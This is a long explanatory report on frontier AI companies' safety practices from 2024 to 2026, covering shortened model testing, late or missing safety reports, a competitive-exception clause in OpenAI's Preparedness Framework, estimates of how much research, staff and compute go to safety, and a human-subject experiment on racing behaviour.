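On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut testing further. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess new models. Some testers had less than a week to assess o3, a model that works through problems step by step before answering.

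The newspaper contrasted this with the six months OpenAI had spent testing GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A tester of o3 called the shorter schedule "a recipe for disaster".

Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the change, because the six months covered much more than testing, while the few days were how long some testers had with a model. OpenAI also tested earlier versions of o3, known as checkpoints, before the final one was ready. A former employee objected that the company was releasing a different model from the one it had evaluated. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure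 as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, confirmed on the record that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time", as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It used only simple agent software, which lets a model use tools and carry out a task in several steps. METR expected that o3 would have performed better with a longer effort, so its results may have understated what the model could do.

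OpenAI said it had made testing faster by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the *Financial Times* that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", as quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. The claim about speed is reasonable, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and mark the answers, whereas GPT-4's testers had to work out many of the questions themselves.

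OpenAI gave a further reason in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the newspaper's report. It could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed tests that could keep up. Under the new rules, every covered model goes through automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group can also ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies. Repeating a six-month investigation would achieve little for a model that is only a small improvement on one OpenAI has already examined closely.

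OpenAI also seems to have left out some tests, and automation does not explain that. It had committed to testing versions of its models given further training in a subject such as virology, to show how dangerous a determined user could make them. The *Financial Times* found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that if the company was not following through on its commitment, "the public deserves to know".

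Automated tests are also better at measuring known dangers than at finding new ones. Someone has to think of a danger before they can write a test for it, and the discovery two months into GPT-4's testing suggests that this can take time. OpenAI treats any single round of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Automation probably explains much of the time saved on routine checks, but not METR's short evaluation or the missing tests.

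The sources said that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester gave a slightly different reason, that demand for the technology had grown and so "they want it out faster". A company with no competitors would also want to sell a popular product sooner, but it could wait a month without losing customers to a rival, which OpenAI could not count on.

The complaint continued in July 2026, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks to test models. Competition was only part of the problem, because harder tests had also become very expensive and testers often had to share a single connection to a model, with limited usage. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed several of these difficulties to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good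 terms with them.

### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable model yet, but did not publish a model card, Google's name for a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that Google had promised such reports three times: at the White House in July 2023, under a code of conduct the G7 agreed that October, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google told them on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

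The model card, dated 16 April, was six pages long. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google explained in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it publishes one detailed technical report for each family of models, after the family becomes generally available. A longer report followed in late June.

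Much of the dispute was therefore about what counts as a release. Google called the March version a preview, but the public could already use it, and the label did not change what dangerous things it could do for them. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a "breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, and to say which outside bodies had tested it and for how long. Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that testers including the UK's AI Security Institute had examined Gemini 2.5. In April, Google had not answered when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American institutes had tested the model.

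Other companies also published system cards late or with little detail. OpenAI released the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launching the tool, and produced none for GPT-4.1. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models did better on many tests. Meta's card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's.

xAI went further and launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Researchers at two rival companies criticised it in public. Boaz Barak of OpenAI noted that even DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published such documents, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless", according to Futurism. Both worked for competitors, but rivals seldom criticise each other's safety work so openly. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, replied on X that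 the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. It had not published the results at that point, and a model card appeared in August.

Without a report, outsiders can't check whether a company's testing was any good until people are already using the model, if at all. The company may still have run the tests. Google and xAI both said they had, and writing up results takes time that a company might spend on the next model instead.

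Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first and best had become stronger and that standards were slipping across the industry. The Trump administration had also cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance had argued at a summit in Paris for policies that favour growth. The companies had made several of their promises when they expected regulation. Once regulation became less likely, they risked less by breaking a promise, whether or not competition had grown fiercer.

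### The clause about rivals

When a reporter for the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the *Financial Times* story, a spokesperson pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The clause applies to models with what OpenAI calls High or Critical capability. A model has High capability in biology, for example, if it could give meaningful help to someone with basic training who wanted to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI normally promises not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it set several conditions for lowering its safeguards in response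 to a rival:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has created the danger.
- It must judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must announce publicly that it is making the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's case for the clause rests on marginal risk, the danger its model adds when a rival's model is already available. If a rival offers a model that will explain to anyone how to make a known pathogen, an attacker whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead. OpenAI's safeguards then prevent fewer attacks but still inconvenience biologists with legitimate questions. Keeping the strictest rules might also drive customers to the less careful company.

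A promise with a stated exception may last longer than an absolute one. A company that expects to abandon its rules under enough pressure does better to say in advance when it would relax them and how far. The exception might also discourage carelessness, because a rival that cuts its safeguards can't be sure of keeping the advantage. Han's conditional players worked this way by copying an opponent's last move, but they helped only in long races.

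The main objection is that one company's recklessness becomes a reason for another to take more risks. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's block 20 per cent. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards considerably and still block more than the rival. Its model might also be more dangerous than the rival's, because it might give better instructions or reach many more people, including some who would never have looked for the alternative.

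The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it would be weakest when OpenAI was most tempted to use the clause. The more harm a rival's model could do, the easier it would be to argue that OpenAI's would add little to the overall risk. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the condition was met. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, its leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Fortune (2025) reported that critics had singled out the clause.

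If every developer adopted OpenAI's clause, they could all lower their standards towards those of the least careful developer. The clause would not by itself lead to endless cuts, because each company would have to keep its standards above those of the rival it was responding to. Anthropic had included a similar provision in a footnote to its safety policy in October 2024.

A less noticed passage of the framework may matter more in practice. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The passage does not require OpenAI to announce when this affects its decision. A rival's carelessness could therefore make an ordinary approval easier without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements.

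OpenAI announced no adjustment under the clause in 2025. In May 2026, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

### Delays and unpublished work

OpenAI also postponed some releases in these years. It demonstrated a new voice mode for ChatGPT along with GPT-4o and planned to give it to a small group of users in late June 2024, but delayed it by a month. OpenAI wanted to make the model better at detecting and refusing certain content, improve the product, and prepare its computers for millions of users. It is unclear how much of the delay was for safety.

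A delay in July 2025 is better evidence of caution. OpenAI was about to release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, one that anyone could download and run. Altman postponed it because the company needed more time to run safety tests and review high-risk areas. He said OpenAI could not take the model back once people had copies. Chinese companies were already offering strong open-weight models, so waiting put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage.

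OpenAI released the model about three weeks later than planned. In the meantime it had run the kind of test Adler asked for, training versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even these versions did not reach its High threshold. The new framework tied such tests to the access users would have, and called for them when OpenAI planned to publish a model's weights. OpenAI was evidently willing to test more slowly and thoroughly when it could not have undone a mistake.

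Calvin French-Owen described working at OpenAI in a blog post that month, *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). He had been an engineer there for about a year and helped to launch Codex, a programming tool that his team built in seven weeks. He wrote that safety was more of a priority than outsiders might think, and that many people worked on it. Most of their work went unpublished, and he thought OpenAI should release more of it.

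If French-Owen was right, counting OpenAI's papers or its well-known safety researchers understates its safety work. But he also saw more focus on practical risks, such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons, than on the risk of an AI system seeking power. Kokotajlo had described a decline in work on the second kind of risk. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI was adding staff to protect its current products while losing people who studied future systems. French-Owen was a product engineer and had no reason to know how much compute the alignment researchers received or whether testers had enough time.

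### Competition and the other explanations

Competition explains the shorter testing better than it explains the end of the Superalignment team. Several people close to the tests said rivals were the reason for the hurry, and OpenAI's claims about automation explain only part of the reduction. By contrast, none of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI refused the team's requests because of a competitor. Demand for ChatGPT and the race to train better models probably made every chip more valuable, but the conflict between Sutskever and Altman explains what happened after November 2023 at least as well. Altman and Brockman may also have sincerely preferred to test current models.

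The clause in the Preparedness Framework is the clearest evidence that a rival's conduct can affect a company's precautions, because OpenAI put it in writing. It is evidence of what OpenAI was prepared to do under pressure, but not evidence that any model became less safe.

Late safety reports are weaker evidence of the effects of competition, because companies under similar pressure behaved differently. Anthropic published a long system card on the day it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for o3 despite the complaints about its testing. Google had more money and staff than either, but took three weeks to publish a six-page report. Competition may have tempted Google and xAI to delay, but both had the resources to publish on time.

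## 2024 to 2026: Counting papers, staff and computing power

Outsiders seldom see how an AI company divides its resources. OpenAI's Superalignment team complained that it got too little compute, and nobody outside the company could check what share it received. Since 2024, several groups have tried to estimate how companies split their resources, using published papers, job postings and staff profiles. In 2026, Anthropic also released some figures on its compute.

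These measures don't require an estimate of how many capability researchers there are worldwide, which is the hardest part of a global comparison. They are shares of totals that someone can at least try to count, such as one company's staff or one year's conference papers. The results still depend heavily on what counts as safety and what the total includes.

### Safety papers at academic conferences

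The largest count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), covers 69,290 main-programme papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025, seven on machine learning and language processing and three on AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of that year's total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. Most of the rise in share came after 2023, when it was still 1.5 per cent. It reached 4 per cent in 2024.

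The number of safety papers grew 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, but the conferences almost tripled in size, so safety papers' share of the total grew 13-fold. There were about 200 other papers for every safety paper in 2020 and about 15 in 2025.

This looks like the opposite of the trend in headcounts, where the gap between capability and safety workers was more likely to be widening. Both trends can be real, because people who aren't safety specialists also write safety papers. A professor of language processing who publishes one paper a year on tricking chatbots adds to the count of papers without joining any organisation on McAleese's list. Some of the 15 other papers are about ethics or reliability, and others apply machine learning to scientific problems, so they aren't all capability research.

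The number of papers also gives a rough check on McAleese's estimate of about 600 full-time-equivalent technical safety researchers in 2025. The 1,282 conference papers of 2025 needed about 1,300 people working full-time if each took one person-year of work, or about 640 if each took half that. These working times are guesses, and many people on McAleese's list don't write for these conferences. Still, the comparison supports the critics who thought he had missed a good deal of academic work, though some of that work would fall outside his definition, which concerns existential risk.

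Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, based on its title and abstract. They instructed it to choose safety or ethics when the class was unclear, so that the first pass would miss as little as possible. Another version of the model then scored how central safety was to each of the 3,172 papers in the safety class. Silva and Oduro dropped those in which safety was a minor topic, leaving 2,182 over the six years.

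That second step is the less reliable one. When they repeated it with a model from a different developer, the two models agreed on 85 per cent of the papers. But most papers pass the test, so two models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One of the two researchers read the 34 papers on which the models had disagreed and sided with the original model on 29. The uncertainty affects the size of the share more than its trend, because the share rose in much the same way before the second step removed any papers.

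### How the definition changes the share

Silva and Oduro define safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They classify work on the reliability of narrower systems separately. For example, they count a paper on fooling a large language model as safety research, but one on fooling an image classifier as reliability research.

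Part of the growth may therefore come from researchers changing what they study rather than why they study it. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 has moved from reliability research to safety research, perhaps with similar methods and motives. More than half of the safety papers in 2020 were about understanding how models work, but by 2025, 60 per cent were about attacking, testing or constraining them. It is hard to say how many of the researchers behind that 60 per cent were new to this kind of problem.

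Most of the 2,182 papers are about three topics, with 761 on interpretability, 422 on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and 398 on alignment training. Only 28 deal mainly with deception and scheming by AI systems, the control of systems that may be misaligned, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

Silva and Oduro go too far when they take the figure of 28 to mean that the field hardly studies the catastrophes it warns about. Better alignment training might also prevent a catastrophe, and so might the research in the 113 papers on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge). Silva and Oduro also left out industry reports, preprints and workshop papers, and companies tend to report dangerous-capability tests in system cards. But the figure is a good reason not to read 6.4 per cent as the share of research devoted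 to the most extreme risks.

A broader definition of safety would produce a very different set of papers. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had already classified papers from many of the same conferences for *Mind the Gap!* (2026), using a definition that included robustness, uncertainty and verification. When Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, their own method put only 27 per cent under safety, with 31 per cent under reliability, 32 per cent under general machine learning and the rest under ethics. Some of the disagreement arose because certain papers, such as those on "conservative" reinforcement learning, use the vocabulary of safety in a different sense.

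It is also unclear whether the total should include ethics papers. Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition because companies use it in their safety frameworks, and to show what it omits. Their main finding is that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names Black communities. About 11 per cent mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Yet one of their examples, a hospital algorithm that refers too few Black patients for treatment, can cause serious harm.

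There were 1,213 ethics papers in 2025. Safety and ethics papers together numbered 2,495, or 12.4 per cent of the year's total, almost double the share for safety alone. But the ethics share hardly changed over the six years, so almost all the growth in the combined share came from safety.

### Papers from the companies

Conference papers come from universities as well as companies, so they reveal little about how a frontier developer spends its effort. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted company and university papers separately. It covered papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from six prominent American universities.

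They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, it counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, 255 of the companies' 1,527 papers (17 per cent) were about safety and reliability, compared with 438 of the universities' 3,578 (12 per cent).

In one of the same study's tables, the row headed "All Generative AI" evidently leaves out the safety papers. It gives the companies 1,272 papers, and adding their 255 safety papers makes 1,527, their total in another table. The universities' figures add up in the same way. Dividing 255 by 1,272 therefore gives too high a safety share for the companies, 20 per cent.

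Even the correct share of 17 per cent can't be compared directly with the 6.4 per cent for conferences. Strauss and colleagues include research on bias, privacy, security and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). They also include work on making models "functional, helpful, and harmless", some of which any company would do to improve its product. They looked only at generative AI, while the conferences cover all of machine learning.

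The companies' figure also mostly reflects Google, which had 969 of the 1,527 papers. OpenAI had 64 and Anthropic had 62. With counts that small, one missing paper can matter, and the researchers noticed that their data seemed to lack one of OpenAI's most cited papers, on training language models to follow instructions.

Strauss and colleagues were more interested in which topics the companies studied than in how much research they did. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only about 4 per cent of their papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or legal liability, compared with 6 per cent of the universities' papers. None of the papers on how models influence behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already begun to sue over such harms.

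Strauss and colleagues offer commercial incentives as one explanation. Alignment research can improve a product, while a study showing that the product harms its users may help somebody sue the company. They also blame a belief among researchers that future autonomous systems pose the greatest danger. If the commercial explanation is right, competition may affect which safety problems a company studies even when it doesn't reduce the company's total safety work.

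An earlier review, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), examined the choice of topics more closely. It found 80 papers about preventing large-scale accidents or misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. It didn't count the companies' other papers, so its figures can't give the share of research that went to safety.

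Of the 80 papers from two and a half years of work at three companies, 31 were about improving human feedback, the kind of training that made chatbots both safer and easier to sell. Another 19 were about interpretability and 10 about robustness. Excluding the human feedback papers would leave 49, but there is a case for keeping some of those 31 because they study how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research, and their largest category includes both.

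They also considered what each company stood to gain from each topic. A company might want a better reputation, an easier time with regulators or a more useful product. In three areas they found few or no papers and expected the incentives to stay weak:

- Multi-agent safety deals with the dangers that arise when AI systems interact. They found no papers on it.
- Safety by design looks for systems whose good behaviour researchers could prove mathematically, for instance. There were two papers.
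- Model organisms of misalignment are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them, as Hubinger planned to do with his chatbot's hidden "paperclip" goal. There was one paper.

Delaney and colleagues thought these areas might progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities supported them. This claim is narrower than saying that there is a general shortage of safety researchers. A company could hire many more people to work on human feedback without filling these gaps.

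### Blog posts and the work that companies keep secret

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates how the share of safety research changed over time. He collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's website, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He then had a language model classify each one, from its title alone, as safety, capability or something else, and fitted a curve to the results for each company.

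The safety share rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind. It clearly fell at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. Finke called this the biggest surprise in his data, but suggested that Anthropic's product teams might have started publishing more. A reader pointed out that Anthropic put many safety posts only on a separate alignment website, which Finke had not searched. Finke accepted that he would need a second version. The apparent decline is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic did less safety work.

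Another reader made the more basic objection that AI companies publish a good deal of safety work but rarely publish research that would help a rival improve its own frontier models. A count of publications therefore leaves out much of the capability research it is supposed to compare with safety work. Finke replied that he would have expected successful capability research to be published after perhaps six months, though he had never worked at one of these companies. The reader insisted that most of it is never published.

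A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Comparing safety with all other research as odds (one paper to five, for example) gives

odds among published papers = odds in all research × (share of safety work published / share of other work published)

Suppose a company publishes half of its safety research and a tenth of everything else. If it completes 1,000 studies and 40 of them are about safety, it publishes 20 safety studies and 96 others. An outsider who counted the published papers would conclude that safety made up 17 per cent of the company's research, when the true share is 4 per cent.

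Strauss and colleagues found the same share for the five companies. The example shows that 17 per cent is compatible with a much smaller effort, but not that the true share is 4 per cent, because its publication rates are invented.

Secrecy can also hide safety research. French-Owen, the former OpenAI engineer, wrote that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Delaney and colleagues give good reasons for not publishing, such as keeping attackers from learning how a safeguard works, and ordinary ones, such as the weeks it takes to write a paper. If safety work goes unpublished more often than other research, counting papers understates its share.

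Safety probably makes up a larger share of developers' published papers than of their work on the models at the centre of the race, because capability findings are worth more to competitors than most safety results and so are less likely to be published. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its chatbots, which lowers the safety share of its papers.

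Changes in secrecy can also produce a false trend. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of generative-AI papers from Google DeepMind fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite a press report that the company might be holding back research for competitive reasons. If growing competition leads a company to stop publishing its capability work, safety becomes a larger share of its papers, and the company could look more careful by this measure even though nobody has moved to a safety team.

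### Safety staff at four companies

Staff numbers avoid the problem of unpublished work, but the companies don't release them. Olson (2026) asked the companies for figures for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column of 18 March that the Indian newspaper Mint also published as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* When they declined, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate.

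Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources, and identified 373 people working full-time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It put the four companies' total staff at more than 11,000, so safety staff made up at most 3.4 per cent.

The firm tried to count generously. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and people who took part in bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report faults. It also counted work on security and on preventing chatbots from driving users into psychosis. Olson still thought the firm had probably missed some people, because public profiles do not fully show who does what.

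OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the numbers were too low. Glass.ai had found 119 people at Anthropic, which said the figure "materially understates" how many of its staff spend their days reducing risks from advanced AI. It described safety as part of all its key teams rather than a separate department. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing. None of the three supplied a better number, and xAI didn't answer.

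Anthropic's reply has some merit. An engineer who builds a system for training models may spend a third of the week making them harder to misuse. That work won't appear on the engineer's LinkedIn profile, and a count by job title misses it. But Anthropic knows far better than Glass.ai how its employees spend their time, and could have estimated the hours missed. Because it refused to give a figure, the outside estimate is the best one available.

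Glass.ai's total is more than four times the 85 technical staff that McAleese listed at three of these companies six months earlier. Glass.ai also counted xAI, but that can't account for most of the difference, because it found three times as many people at Anthropic as McAleese did.

The different definitions explain more of the gap between the two counts. Someone who blocks malware requests or tests a product's effect on vulnerable users would fit Glass.ai's description but might not appear on McAleese's list of research teams. McAleese also estimated full-time equivalents, whereas Glass.ai counted some people only loosely connected to a company. Hiring in the six months between the counts probably added some people, but Anthropic is unlikely to have tripled its safety staff in that time.

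Glass.ai's 373 is therefore closer to the number of people who protect the public from AI in any way, and McAleese's 85 is closer to the number who do specialised safety research. Both figures could be too low.

Like the company totals behind the 2023 ratios, the total of 11,000 includes lawyers and salespeople, so it exaggerates how far capability researchers outnumber safety researchers.

### Who the companies are hiring

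Job postings give some idea of how large the rest of the payroll may be. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the same four companies' open positions in early March 2026 for Epoch AI, which tracks AI development. Research accounted for only 12 per cent of the openings at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI.

Sales and related work was the largest category of job openings at both companies. In a year, its share had grown from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. Many of these jobs were for engineers who would help customers use AI. Such jobs made up 11 per cent of Anthropic's openings and 17 per cent of OpenAI's.

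Hiring sales staff lowers the proportion of a company's employees who work on safety, even if no safety researcher leaves. If a company with 100 safety staff among 2,000 employees hires another 1,000 people to sell its products, the proportion falls from 5 per cent to 3.3 per cent. The change may reflect the company's priorities, but the ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers stays the same.

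If only a tenth of the 11,000 employees were researchers, roughly in line with the postings, and all 373 safety staff were among those 1,100 people, a third of the researchers would be working on safety. That share is certainly too high, because many of the 373 aren't researchers and many of the engineers who make models more capable aren't in the research category. A company's openings also overstate the share of staff in the departments that are growing fastest. The share of technical staff working on safety is somewhere between 3 per cent and a third, and the public information doesn't allow a much better estimate.

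Denain and Hutcheson did not separate safety from other research, and a safety job might also appear under engineering or policy. They also warn that openings do not correspond directly to employees. One advertisement for a research engineer may lead to ten hires or none. OpenAI had 21 openings in chip development, about 3 per cent of its total, which implies around 700 openings altogether and about 50 in research. With so few research openings, a few advertisements that each lead to several hires could make research's share of hires quite different from its share of openings.

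The job postings are better evidence about competition, because both companies were putting much of their recruitment into winning and keeping customers, as one would expect if each feared losing them to the other. Whether this reduced safety work depends on how the companies would otherwise have spent the money, and more sales could also pay for more safety researchers.

### Anthropic's figures for compute

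In September 2026 Anthropic reported that 6 per cent of its compute for AI research and development went to safety in a sample week in July. The share was 12 per cent within the research and development done by AI systems. OpenAI had never given a figure of this kind for its Superalignment team.

These are the most direct measurements from this period because they come from the company's own records. But they cover only one week at one company, which decided for itself what to call safety. A large training run can occupy a company's chips for weeks, so the share might be quite different in a week without one.

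Safety researchers can have enough chips even if their share of compute is low. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, whereas many interpretability experiments run on an existing model. The training run counts as capability work, even though safety researchers need the finished model. An equal split of compute would therefore be a strange target. A more informative measure would be how often a company turns down its safety researchers' requests for compute, which was the complaint at OpenAI.

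The 6 per cent figure is also not directly comparable with OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of all the compute it had secured, because Anthropic's figure is a share of research and development compute only. Anthropic also uses chips to serve its customers, so safety research must have used less than 6 per cent of the company's total compute that week.

### The proposal to spend a third

Whether any of these shares is low depends on how much would be enough. Yoshua Bengio and other researchers suggested a benchmark in *Science* in 2024, calling on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use.

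Their proposal concerns money, which none of the counts measures. But a budget pays for both staff and chips, so the compute figure limits how large safety's share of the whole budget could be. If half of Anthropic's research and development budget went on compute, and the week in July was typical, safety would receive 6 per cent of that half. To reach a third overall, it would need about 61 per cent of the other half, which pays for people and everything else. If compute took 70 per cent of the budget, safety would need 97 per cent of the rest.

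Anthropic was therefore almost certainly well short of a third, unless the week was very unusual or the company's definition of safety was much narrower than the one Bengio and his co-authors had in mind. Their target is easier to reach because it includes ethical use, but even on the broadest count, safety and ethics together made up only 12 per cent of conference papers in 2025.

The one-third target is a judgement about priorities rather than a calculation. A company that misses it spends less on safety than these researchers think it should, but the target doesn't establish how much spending would make the technology safe.

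The table lists the main counts and the total used for each. The shares range from 3 to 17 per cent, but averaging them would be meaningless because the totals differ.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers, 2025 (Silva and Oduro) | 1,282 on safety | 20,160 papers | 6.4% | Narrow definition, and little information about companies |
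| The same, with ethics | 2,495 on safety or ethics | 20,160 papers | 12.4% | Includes work on harms that some people would not call safety |
| Company papers, 2020 to March 2025 (Strauss and colleagues) | 255 on safety and reliability | 1,527 on generative AI | 17% | Companies keep much capability research secret |
| University papers, same period (Strauss and colleagues) | 438 on safety and reliability | 3,578 on generative AI | 12% | Six American universities only |
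| Company safety papers, 2022 to July 2024 (Delaney and colleagues) | 80 | Not counted | None | Shows the choice of topics, not the share |
| Staff at four companies, March 2026 (Olson) | 373 in safety | More than 11,000 employees | At most 3.4% | Relies on public profiles, and the total includes sales and office staff |
| Open positions, March 2026 (Denain and Hutcheson) | Research of all kinds | All openings | 12% at Anthropic, 7% at OpenAI | Does not separate safety |
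| Compute, one week in July 2026 (Anthropic) | Safety | All AI research and development | 6% | One week, by the company's own definition |
| The same week, AI-driven work only (Anthropic) | Safety | AI-driven research and development | 12% | Covers only part of the research |

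## 2026: Experiments and new models of the race

Figures for staff and compute show how a company divides its resources, but not how it would have divided them without rivals. In 2026, several groups studied the effect of competition by asking people to play a small race for money or by calculating what companies would do under stated assumptions. Their papers are all recent preprints or working papers, so other researchers have had little time to check them.

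### People in the Safe and Unsafe game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the race game that Han and colleagues had studied with simulated players in 2019. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Participants earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices.

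Each participant played a company racing against one anonymous rival. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps, and then saw the other's choice. From the fifth round on, the race had a 0.2 probability of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever had taken the most steps won £2, and tied players split the prize. An Unsafe choice also earned about 3p more per round than a Safe one, whatever the rival did.

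A player who won or tied could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds faced a 20 per cent risk. The loser always kept the small earnings from each round.

These rules make a small risk very tempting. Over nine rounds, a player who always chooses Safe takes 9 steps. A rival who chooses Unsafe once takes 9.5 and wins the whole prize, at a risk of less than 7 per cent if the maximum risk is 60 per cent. Two players who always choose Safe can expect £1.18 each. If both always choose Unsafe, they also tie, and each can expect £1.22 if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 54p if it is 60 and 14p if it is 90. Both players therefore do clearly better in the two riskier versions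 if both always choose Safe.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90. Fernández Domingos and Han had publicly registered two predictions before collecting any data, and neither was confirmed. They expected people to be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict their behaviour.

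The researchers report the differences as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread among individuals. It was −0.03 between the 60 and 90 per cent versions, which is almost no difference. The 10 per cent version differed from the others by 0.34 and 0.32, a small to moderate effect, but that comparison is unreliable. The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing how people played the other two, and 69 per cent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and the influence of paired players on each other, they could no longer distinguish the difference from chance.

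### Copying a rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The strongest was that people tended to copy their rivals. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. For example, someone with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe choice would have about a 70 per cent chance after an Unsafe one.

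Some of this may reflect chance pairings of two reckless people, who would make matching choices without copying each other. Another analysis in the paper accounts for this by letting each pair have its own general level of recklessness. In that analysis, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.3 if the player had just chosen Safe, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and by a factor of 1.8 if the player had just chosen Unsafe. This adjustment may overcorrect, because copying also makes the two members of a pair more alike. People probably copied each other, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

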